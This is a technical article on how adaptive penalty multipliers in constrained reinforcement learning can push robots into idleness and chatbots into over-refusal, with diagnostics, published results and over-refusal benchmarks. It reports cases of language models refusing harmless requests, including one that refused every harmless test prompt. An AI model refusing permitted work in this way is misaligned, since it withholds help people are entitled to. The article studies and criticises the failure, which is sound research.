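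Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best, and they attribute this to the changing slope of the frontiers. On Goal, the basic update gained about 16 points of return when its cost rose from 9 to 25.5, or roughly one point per unit of cost. At that rate, an agent that stays 5 units under its limit gives up about 5 of its 23 points. On Hopper, the basic update returned 1,683 at both limits, although its cost was nearly 15 times as high at the looser one. The same excess caution can therefore greatly reduce return in one run and have no noticeable effect in another.

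The slope can also change within a task. Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steeper again, while Button's slope stays fairly even. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at cost limits from both steep and flat regions, such as 15 and 40 on Goal, or 5, 200 and 400 on Hopper.

The comparison is less informative about PID control, because the study tested only one set of gains. K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, compared with a learning rate of 0.035 for the basic update. On Goal with a limit of 10, PID control ended about 17 over the limit. If λ changes once every 20,000 steps, an excess of 17 adds only about 3 to λ over the whole run. λ started at 1 and the estimated balancing value was 4.67, so the run may have ended before λ could rise far enough.

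### Score the null policy

The easiest test is to run a scripted agent that does nothing and record its return and constraint cost. If the trained agent's scores and movements match the scripted agent's, it is idle. If the scripted agent breaks the limit, as it would in a power plant that has to meet demand, the constraint can't be what makes doing nothing attractive.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* includes this baseline in a test on SafeLife, a set of puzzles in which agents create or remove patterns of living cells. Agents lose points for disturbing other patterns, and the combined score is

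75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

The null policy, which does nothing for 1,000 steps, scores zero. In the pattern-creation task, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, whatever the penalty on side effects. An agent that completes half the task in the full time earns 37.5 points, and side effects of 0.19 would cancel them. Without the null policy as a baseline, a designer could pick the best of these agents without noticing that doing nothing would have scored higher.

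The baseline can also show that an agent isn't idle. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost limit to zero and trained ten existing methods on harder versions of several Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the Goal task with the Point robot, PID control ended with a return of −2.3 and a cost of 17. A stationary robot would score about zero on both, because the reward depends on progress towards the goal and the hazards don't move. The PID agent was therefore active, moving away from goals and touching hazards.

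Sometimes the reward itself makes the null policy the best one. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated humanoids for using little muscular effort and relied on limits, including one on walking speed, to make them walk. They note that without those limits, the best policy is not to walk. An agent that is idle even when trained at λ = 0 may have this problem, and changing the multiplier won't solve it.

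### Train with fixed multipliers at the same limit

A sweep of fixed multipliers can show whether the limit allows a better policy than doing nothing. If one of these runs meets the limit and earns clearly more than the idle run, the limit isn't too strict, and the most likely cause of the collapse is how λ changed during training.

Failure in the sweep is weaker evidence than success, because one good compliant policy shows that the limit is not too strict, while even many bad runs may have missed such a policy. In Spoor and colleagues' Ant runs at a limit of 25, PID control reached a return of 3,332 within the limit, although the fixed multiplier's average return of −2,602 might on its own have suggested that the limit was impossible.

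A sweep of penalty settings can also miss the useful range. In SafeLife's pattern-removal task, the exact penalty made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to nearly zero only after the agent had stopped earning reward. Weights & Biases found no setting in between that was both safe and effective. Milosevic and colleagues report a similar result for a car that presses buttons, where fixed penalty settings for one of their algorithms either failed to meet the cost limit or made the reward collapse. Such results could come from a limit that is too strict or from a learner that can't find the policies in between.

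Running a different algorithm on the same task helps to separate these explanations. In preliminary tests on Circle, Spoor and colleagues found that SAC produced a frontier with a worse trade-off than PPO's, so a measured frontier depends on the learner as well as the task. Wagner and colleagues provide a closer comparison on Point's Goal task, where a Lagrangian version of TRPO had a return of 0.11 at a cost of 17, while their own method had a return of 2.4 at a cost of 18. Neither met the limit of zero, but the costs are so similar that strictness alone can't explain the difference in return.

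### Plot λ, cost, reward and activity together

At the solution of a constrained problem,

λ × (J_C − d) = 0.

At the solution, either the multiplier λ is zero or the agent's cost equals the limit. An agent with a large λ and a cost far below the limit therefore hasn't reached the solution, whereas one held back by a strict limit should have a cost close to it. On Push with a limit of 10, an agent trained with the basic update earned a return of only 0.6 but had a cost of 8.9, so its low return did not come from standing still.

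Four patterns are worth looking for. The balancing value in the table comes from the fixed-multiplier sweep.

| λ | Cost and activity | Likely cause | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above balance and falling | Cost near zero, agent idle | Windup that is still draining | The agent may stay idle after λ has fallen |
| At or below balance | Cost near zero, agent idle | A policy or critic that no longer learns from acting | The estimated balance may be too high |
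| Steady | Cost at the limit, agent active but earning little | A strict limit | The learner may have missed a better policy |
| Rising | Cost above the limit, agent active | An agent that hasn't learned to comply | No policy may meet the limit |

If windup is the cause, an idle agent with zero cost needs about (λ − λ*)/(ηd) updates to bring λ back to its balancing value λ*, which is 52 in the worked example. If the agent is still idle well after that, the second row applies. With a limit of zero, λ can't fall at all, so waiting won't help.

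The plots should show single runs, since averages can hide swings, and should include a direct measure of activity, such as distance travelled. Spoor and colleagues plot λ, return and cost together, but they average over seeds and don't plot movement. Cost can't replace a measure of activity where moving obstacles may hit a stationary robot.

### Lower λ from a saved checkpoint

A plot shows that a high λ and idleness occur together. To test whether the penalty is keeping the agent idle, the designer has to change λ while keeping everything else fixed.

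This test requires a complete checkpoint of the idle agent, including its critics, the optimiser's internal state and any stored experience. One copy continues training as before, a second trains with λ held at a value that worked in the sweep, and a third trains with λ held at zero. Under PID control, the designer also has to override the stored total, which would otherwise restore the old penalty.

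If the copy with the moderate λ starts working again and stays within the limit while the unchanged copy remains idle, the penalty was keeping the agent idle, and the limit leaves room for useful work. The unchanged copy may still recover by itself, so it should run until λ has had time to fall.

If the agent becomes active again only at λ = 0 and its cost then exceeds the limit, the limit is more likely to be too strict. This result isn't conclusive, because an active policy that stays within the limit may exist at some λ between the two settings. Testing a few intermediate values would narrow the untested range.

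If an agent stays idle even at λ = 0, neither the current penalty nor the limit can explain its inaction, because the cost no longer affects its score. The cause may be a flat region in the reward, an outdated critic or too little exploration. Retraining the reward critic is a sensible next step, since it restored much of the lost reward in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The test at λ = 0 also has to run long enough for the agent to recover, which can take a very long time if its policy almost never acts.

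Neither Spoor and colleagues nor Wagner and colleagues ran this test. It takes much less compute than a full sweep, and it directly checks for the last step of inaction collapse, in which the agent stays idle after the penalty ends.

### Restart with a smaller initial λ

Restarting from scratch tests whether early training caused the problem. Spoor and colleagues began every adaptive run at λ = 1. For Hopper with a limit of 400, they estimated a balancing value of 0.07, so λ started at about 14 times that value. A restart at 0.05 would show whether the high starting value had a lasting effect.

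If the restarted agents do the task within the limit, the limit allows a good policy, and the original agent's failure depended on its training history. The restarts could still have succeeded by chance, however. If three runs in ten collapse at random, three restarts have a 34 per cent chance of all succeeding even if the initial λ makes no difference. With ten restarts, the chance drops to 3 per cent.

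If the agents become idle again, the limit may be too strict, but the extra early violations under a low starting value can also make the multiplier overreact again. In the worked example, λ started at zero and still reached 1.5. A second set of restarts with a smaller multiplier learning rate would help rule out an overreacting multiplier.

### Very small cost budgets

Loosening the limit to see whether the agent improves doesn't separate the two causes, because a looser limit also lets λ fall faster. An improvement could come from either the extra allowance or a quicker recovery from windup. This ambiguity remains even though *HASARD* found that PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward as the limit tightened, as a return-cost frontier would predict.

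Methods without a multiplier avoid this ambiguity. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trained PPOSauté, which tracks the agent's remaining budget instead of adjusting λ, with cost budgets of 25 and 5. For Ant, the smaller budget cut cost from 17.5 to 3.9 and barely changed the return, which fell from 2,711 to 2,704. On the 16 navigation tasks, the smaller budget also lowered cost, but PPOSauté still exceeded it on every task.

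Wagner and colleagues compared limits of 0 and 15 for four methods. They measured safe reward, which counts any episode with a violation as zero. On Point's Push task, all four methods had negative safe rewards at a limit of 0 and positive ones at 15. Raising the limit to 15 also reduced the share of episodes without a violation from 77–84 per cent to 58–64 per cent. Two of the methods, CPO and its variant C-TRPO, have no slowly adjusted multiplier, so windup can't explain their poor results at a limit of 0.

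Videos of the trained agents show some idleness. On a swimming task with a limit of zero, robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO sometimes swam backwards or stayed in place. On Circle, cars trained with the same methods drove back and forth near the centre and rarely broke the constraint.

Wagner and colleagues explain how this can happen even when a rewarding policy with zero cost exists. Suppose an agent earns its reward in a second room, where one action is safe and another is costly. Entering the room and taking the safe action has no cost. But as long as the agent sometimes picks the costly action, entering more often raises its expected cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. An agent that initially enters one time in ten can earn at most a tenth of the best reward.

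The paper's own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only 75 per cent of the cost reduction it could, which leaves some room to improve the reward. In the example, the agent can keep entering the second room while it learns to act safely there. On Point's Goal task, SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6, compared with −1.3 for CPO, but 32 per cent of its episodes included a violation, compared with 14 per cent for CPO. On Hopper's speed-limited task, CPO did slightly better than SB-TRPO, with a return of 880 at zero cost, so even a limit of zero doesn't always prevent useful work.

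## How are adaptive multipliers used in language-model safety training?

For a chatbot, the null policy is to refuse every request. Refusals rarely contain anything harmful, so a chatbot that always refuses can meet a limit on harmful output while being useless. Since 2023, researchers have trained language models with the same kind of adaptive multiplier used to train robots. If the multiplier overshoots, it could in principle push a chatbot into refusing, much as it pushes a robot into standing still.

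### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already follows instructions, called the reference model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives two responses the scores R₁ and R₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))). PPO or a similar algorithm then trains a copy of the reference model to write high-scoring responses. A penalty of strength β on departures from the reference model discourages text that exploits flaws in the reward model.

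A single preference ranking of responses mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

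Ideally, no response would have a cost above the limit. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, the method limits the average cost J_C instead. The limit d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where α is its learning rate and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for J_C.

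Under this rule λ never reaches zero, and it moves faster when it is large. In the first round, α was 0.01 and λ started at 1, so an average cost 5 above the limit would raise λ to 1.9 in 10 updates and to 6.9 in 18. If the average then dropped to 5 below the limit, λ would return to 1 in about 16 updates. A robot's multiplier falls slowly because its cost can't go below zero, but a chatbot's cost score can be far below its limit, so λ can fall as quickly as it rose. The moving average still adds some delay, like the smoothing in PID control.

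Each policy update then maximises (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where R and C are a response's reward and cost. *Responsive Safety* uses the same rescaling.

### When a refusal scores best

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The scores below are invented.

| Response | R | C | R − λC at λ = 0.2 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a toxic gas | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 | −6 |
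| List of mixtures to avoid | 4 | −1 | 4.2 | 5 | 7 |
| Refusal | −2 | −4 | −1.2 | 2 | 10 |

The list of mixtures scores best when λ is between 0.4 and 2. Above 2, the refusal scores best, even though the list is safe.

In general, a refusal beats a safe answer when

λ > (R_answer − R_refusal) / (C_answer − C_refusal).

This can happen only if the cost model rates the refusal as safer than the safe answer. If both had a cost of −4, no multiplier would make the refusal score higher than the answer. A chatbot's incentive to refuse therefore depends on how the cost model ranks acceptable responses.

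Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model scores harmless responses badly. Training on a comparison between two harmless responses still pushes one score up and the other down. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero, into the unsafe range.

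They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. One reply it rated unsafe told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. Another refused to help someone obtain government data and called the idea "dangerous and unethical". Errors like the second penalise refusals, so a bad cost model doesn't always push training towards refusal.

Pandit and colleagues used two cost models to score 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF chatbot. The Safe RLHF cost model marked 94 as safe. Their own model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. Errors this large could keep λ rising even while the chatbot behaves acceptably. But Dai and colleagues reported that their cost models classified 85 to 96 per cent of test responses correctly, so the count of 94 may partly reflect unfamiliar prompts.

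### The pull of the reference model

A robot usually has no equivalent of the reference model, which makes a move to blanket refusal harder. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy for a fixed λ. In the notation used here, the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^((R − λC)/β),

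where π_ref is the reference model's probability. A response that the reference model rarely writes therefore needs a large lead in score to become common.

Suppose the reference model refuses the question about cleaners 1 per cent of the time and otherwise lists the mixtures to avoid. The refusal's lead in score is 3λ − 6. Refusals become the more common response when this lead exceeds β × ln 99, or about 4.6β. With β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, that happens at λ = 2.15, instead of 2 without the penalty, and with β = 1 it happens at 3.53. The penalty therefore raises the λ at which refusals become more common, but a large enough λ still makes them so.

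Safe RLHF's version behaves differently at high λ. It splits the reference penalty evenly between reward and cost, so after the division by 1 + λ the penalty's strength is β/2 at any λ. The refusal's lead becomes (3λ − 6)/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 3. In this example, refusals would remain a minority at any λ if β/2 were above 0.65. The published β/2 of 0.05 is far below that threshold, though the comparison depends on the scale of the scores.

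Dai and colleagues also kept training the chatbot on ordinary instructions and answers, which should discourage it from refusing everyday requests. But each new round used the previous round's chatbot as its reference model, so if one round had ended with too many refusals, the penalty in the next would have helped preserve them.

The reference penalty can also help a chatbot recover from refusing too much, because even after λ has fallen, it still lowers the score for refusals that the reference model would rarely have written. But if the chatbot refuses almost every request, PPO has few helpful answers to learn from, just as it has few useful actions to learn from when a robot stays idle.

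### What an average cost can hide

If 80 per cent of responses have a cost of −2 and 20 per cent have a cost of 8, the average cost is zero. The chatbot then meets a limit of zero even though one response in five is harmful.

Negative costs also let refusals offset harm elsewhere. With the scores in the example, refusing a harmless question has a cost of −4, which cancels out a harmful answer with a cost of 4. A chatbot could then be too cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others while λ stayed steady. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

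*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets limits for individual prompts instead, so extra caution on one prompt can't offset harm on another. The probability of a refusal must stay above a threshold on every unsafe prompt, while training keeps the model close to a helpful reference model on ordinary prompts. Someone still has to decide which prompts are unsafe, and the model would have to refuse any harmless prompt mislabeled as unsafe.

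### Safe RLHF against fixed weights

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness (Elo is a scale based on head-to-head comparisons). A chatbot that refused everything would be unlikely to gain that much in helpfulness, although many of the prompts concerned safety, so the ratings are weaker evidence about everyday requests.

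The published curves for the first round show λ and the moving average of cost, but not the refusal rate. Dai and colleagues report that λ falls once the model meets the constraint, as it is supposed to, and they credit this with preventing excessive emphasis on harmlessness.

The researchers also trained with seven fixed weights on cost. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness too much, while 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to the adaptive multiplier's performance but still did worse, as judged by GPT-4.

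This supports adapting the weight, but the comparison included no fixed weight between 2 and 5. The high weights also enlarged the updates, because the published formula for fixed weights, R − νC, does not divide by 1 + ν. The high-weight models may have refused more often, but Dai and colleagues report win rates for them, not refusals.

### Newer ways to adapt the multiplier

Like ReLOAD, Li and colleagues' method applies optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier so that the last policy converges. At each step, it forecasts the next policy and multiplier from the previous pair. It then updates the actual policy using the forecast multiplier, and the actual multiplier using the forecast policy.

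The final policy provably converges to the best one if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the final policy is near the best one, with a gap that depends on errors in estimating scores and representing policies. The proof also assumes that the reference model gives every response some minimum probability, so that training never rules out a useful answer.

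Li and colleagues illustrate the need for optimism with a problem like the product xy, which has no reference penalty. In a chatbot's training, that penalty damps the swings, so they may be smaller than in the example.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) save memory by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They first train one model on helpfulness comparisons, then train a second on harmlessness comparisons, using the first to supply the information about helpfulness that those comparisons lack.

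Their adaptive version started from a model trained at a fixed λ of 2, capped λ at 10 and ran for only 20 training steps. λ rose while the cost was above its limit and fell once the cost was below it. In the main comparison, the adaptive version did significantly better than the fixed λ of 2, although Safe RLHF's third-round model did even better on Safe RLHF's own test prompts.

A separate test varied the cost limit. Higher scores are better in both columns.

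| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |

Helpfulness fell by 5.7 points when the limit was lowered from 1.5 to 1.495. Such a large drop after such a small change looks more like unstable training or random variation than a steep trade-off. More refusals could explain the low helpfulness, but Du and colleagues don't count refusals.

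The table is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison. With the same test prompts and scoring models, a fixed λ of 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, both better than the adaptive version's scores at the researchers' chosen limit of 1.495.

### Penalties without a running total

CS-RLHF, the method that Pandit and colleagues propose, drops the adaptive multiplier. It maximises

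J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d),

with a fixed λ. The penalty disappears as soon as the average cost is within the limit, so past violations can't build up. In the cleaners example, the list of mixtures then beats the refusal by 4 to −2 whatever λ is. While the average cost is above the limit, however, the full penalty applies, and with λ above 2 the pressure favours refusals until the average comes down.

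Pandit and colleagues state that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value the reward can take. If rewards can be negative, two policies' rewards can differ by as much as 2R_max, so the guarantee needs λ to be at least 2R_max/ε. In practice, the researchers choose a moderate λ by experiment.

Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into harmful answers. They preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness by 677 to 455 and for helpfulness by 602 to 503, with the rest tied. CS-RLHF also had a new cost model, trained on absolute safety labels instead of comparisons, so these results can't show whether the fixed penalty helped.

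Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, chooses λ beforehand and applies it when the model answers, so the chatbot doesn't need retraining. In the simplest version, the model writes several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC. To choose λ, LARA scores sample responses to a small set of prompts. The expected cost of the ideal policy never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the value that just meets the cost limit.

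For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, the search gave λ = 0.6. With no penalty, the responses were highly harmful, while λ = 2 made them less helpful for little gain in safety. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance in the comparison. LARA is better suited to avoiding lasting inaction because its λ does not change the model's weights. If λ is too high and the chatbot refuses too often, lowering λ takes effect in the next answer.

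The choice of judge affected these results. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ, and its helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 also tends to rate safer models as more helpful on sensitive questions. Such a judge could fail to penalize unnecessary refusals, which is a reason for caution about Safe RLHF's fixed-weight comparison too.

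*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the same formula for the best policy when training on recorded comparisons. The formula gives the policy for each λ, so only the multipliers need to be optimised, and that problem is convex. The multipliers can therefore be updated without waiting for the policy to learn.

### Measured refusals

Dai and colleagues warn that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful, and Du and colleagues give a model that refuses harmful questions as an example of a policy within the limit. Neither study reports a chatbot that collapsed into refusing everything, and Safe RLHF answered most harmless prompts in a test by Pandit and colleagues. They used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and their human reviewers found that Safe RLHF correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts, compared with 225 for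 CS-RLHF.

Of these studies, work on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes closest to recording λ together with refusals. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic. It usually also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the multiplier's effect. If a response to a harmful prompt has reward 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is its estimated probability of being harmful, raising λ increases the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor.

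In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) found that the multiplier on harm climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model was no safer than one trained without a limit. A high multiplier therefore does not always mean a heavy penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by standardising the reward and each cost separately before weighting them.

Han used this corrected form to train a small model that answers questions about images and text. The training limited harmful help to 10 per cent of harmful prompts and refusals to 10 per cent of harmless ones. The limit on refusals works like the success constraint that stopped Roy and colleagues' video-game character from doing nothing, because refusing too many harmless prompts raises the multiplier that penalises refusals.

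A frozen language model estimated both rates during training, and it overestimated refusals. On harmless prompts it estimated a rate of 18 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent. With this error, even a model that never refused would have appeared to exceed the limit. At a multiplier learning rate of 0.5, an apparent excess of 0.08 adds 0.04 to λ per step, or 3.2 over the run's 80 steps. In one run λ reached 2.8. Han then corrected the estimates with 200 labelled responses per question. The table gives averages over three runs, with multipliers from the end of training.

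| Training | Harmful help, % | Harmless prompts refused, % | λ on harm | λ on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Limits, uncorrected estimates | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Limits, corrected estimates | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Here a measurement error clearly raised the multiplier, but the higher multiplier discouraged refusals and so weakened the limit on harm. With the correction, harmful help fell by nearly half. Refusals rose slightly in a test of only 100 prompts, and the refusal rate was at most 2 per cent on a larger set of 400.

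An overestimate of harm would move λ in the more dangerous direction, making the model more inclined to refuse. Han's design offers some protection because the harm cost applies only to prompts already labelled harmful. Refusing a harmless prompt can't reduce that cost, and it loses the ordinary reward for a useful answer. In a single run with no limit on refusals, the model refused only 3 of the 100 harmless test prompts.

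## Is over-refusal in language models the same failure?

A language model over-refuses when it refuses harmless requests. This resembles a robot standing still, and similar incentives can produce both. But researchers have also produced heavy over-refusal in training without an adaptive multiplier, including one model that refused every harmless prompt in its test set.

### Measuring over-refusal

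*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a python process". The user wants to stop a running program, but the question contains the word "kill" and seems to be about a snake. A model that has learned to refuse violent requests may refuse this one too.

An over-refusal benchmark measures a model's over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts of this kind that the model refuses. It also needs harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero. *XSTest*, which Pandit and colleagues used in the test described earlier, pairs its harmless prompts with unsafe lookalikes. A Stanford catalogue of results for 81 models now lists *XSTest* as saturated, so it no longer separates the best models well.

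The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The scoring published with a sample of *OR-Bench*, a collection of about 80,000 prompts, looks for fixed refusal phrases. *FalseReject* (2025) warns that searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can miss subtler refusals, and sorts responses into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests. If a model flatly refuses 10 of 100 harmless prompts and only partly answers another 20, its over-refusal rate is 10 or 30 per cent, depending on whether partial answers count as refusals.

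### Current rates

*RefusalBench* tests models on biology research prompts. Nine models refuse at least 95 per cent of the clearly dangerous ones. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 91 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

The benchmark's score, Youden's J, is the first rate minus the second. Kimi K2.6 therefore scores at most 9 points and Grok 4.20 at least 92. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything.

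Over-refusal rates are also high for some models that take audio input. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of harmless audio queries that resembled harmful ones, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 per cent. Rates already varied widely between models in *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), where several models refused fewer than 15 per cent of borderline cybersecurity prompts, while codellama-70B refused 70 per cent.

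On 1 December 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model refusing everything would get the highest score if only refusals of harmful requests counted. The index therefore uses a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. The refusal rate gets more weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

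The score depends on the type of average. In a simple weighted average with 60 per cent of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 60 out of 100 and one that answered everything would score 40. The F1 score, which some safety studies use, is a harmonic mean, so it gives both models zero.

### Adding more safety examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest early experiment on the cause of over-refusal. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and no reinforcement learning. The training data combined 20,000 ordinary instructions and their answers with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response written by GPT-3.5-turbo, usually a refusal.

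Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B, a small open model, gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples substantially reduced harmful responses. With 2,000 examples, about 9 per cent of the training data, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. A sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the exaggerated caution increased as the researchers added safety data.

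The model still responded to ordinary instructions. Its win rate against an older model on a general test was 33.0 per cent with 2,000 safety examples and 30.2 per cent with none, a difference within the noise. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model over-refused because its training data contained too few harmless prompts that look dangerous. They also expect that more safety data would eventually damage general behaviour, but they didn't test more than 2,000 examples.

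*Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a much larger training programme. False refusals became more common as Meta's researchers added safety data. With all the safety data included, the model refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts, but it refused far more of a deliberately difficult set of borderline prompts. A high refusal rate on borderline prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model refuses ordinary ones.

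*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) repeated this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B and varied the wording of the safety examples. With 256 examples that contained only a statement of refusal, the model complied with 46 per cent of harmless lookalikes. Compliance fell to 32 per cent with 512 examples, 25 per cent with 1,024 and 18 per cent with 2,048. With 512 examples, the model already complied with almost none of the harmful prompts, so adding more made it less useful with almost no gain in safety.

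An adaptive multiplier would decrease once the model met its limit. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, so the model keeps learning to refuse as long as the examples show refusals.

The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the examples gave reasons for not helping but did not state a refusal, the model complied with 65 to 71 per cent of harmless lookalikes at the three smaller data sizes. It complied with 1 to 6 per cent of harmful prompts.

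### A model that refused every harmless test prompt

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case at OpenAI. Annotators rated four responses to each safety-related prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers trained a reward model on these ratings. The first chatbot they trained against this reward model, using PPO, refused every test prompt that it should have answered, and its safety score was "perfect".

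The researchers traced the problem to the ratings. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a low-rated refusal, and high-rated refusals outnumbered low-rated ones three to one across the data. Although safety data made up 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, the model learned to score refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers.

Mu and colleagues then replaced one of the lower-rated responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal and trained again. In a human evaluation, the new chatbot answered 84.7 per cent of harmless prompts and gave no unsafe responses. So a much better policy had already been available, as the definition of inaction collapse requires.

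However, the first chatbot was responding to a faulty score. Refusing a harmless prompt barely lowered its score, so it had little reason to answer, much as a robot has little reason to move when a fixed penalty is too high. No multiplier changed during training. The researchers also replaced the reward model instead of continuing to train the same chatbot, so the case doesn't show whether the refusals would have continued after the score was fixed.

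Their main method, rule-based rewards, corrects the score more directly. A language model checks each response against simple statements, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_helpful is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is a result of these checks and each w is a weight. Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers fit the weights to pairs of ranked responses by minimising

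max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

This loss reaches zero when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. The weights then stay fixed while the chatbot trains, so past violations can't build up in them. An unnecessary refusal lowers the reward as soon as the chatbot produces one.

The human evaluation compared three large models:

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content, % | Harmless prompts answered, % |
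|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Corrected human ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

Rule-based rewards recovered most of the lost helpfulness but reduced safety somewhat. On a public set of unsafe prompts, 96.0 per cent of responses from the model trained with these rewards were free of unsafe content, compared with 99.8 per cent for the model trained on human ratings. The model trained on human ratings refused 4.5 per cent of harmless prompts in XSTest but about 15 per cent in OpenAI's own tests, so a developer who relied on XSTest alone would have underestimated its over-refusal.

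Errors in the safety signal also affected refusals. When Mu and colleagues used a larger, more accurate language model to check responses, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. With weaker checkers, training seemed mainly to encourage refusal. This resembles the problem of a robot whose algorithm overestimates cost, except that here the error changed the reward directly instead of accumulating in a multiplier.

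### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training can also make a model unsafe when a request is worded innocently. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used two different wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 model for technical details of igniting a firework compound. It answered the neutral wording in full but refused a slightly more suspicious one that asked for the same information.

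Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response as

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation has s = 0 and earns nothing however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes safe alternatives as well as direct answers.

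The previous section's question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix shows how this differs from a multiplier. The scores are again invented.

| Response | h | s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a toxic gas | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| List of mixtures to avoid | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Refusal with safety advice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
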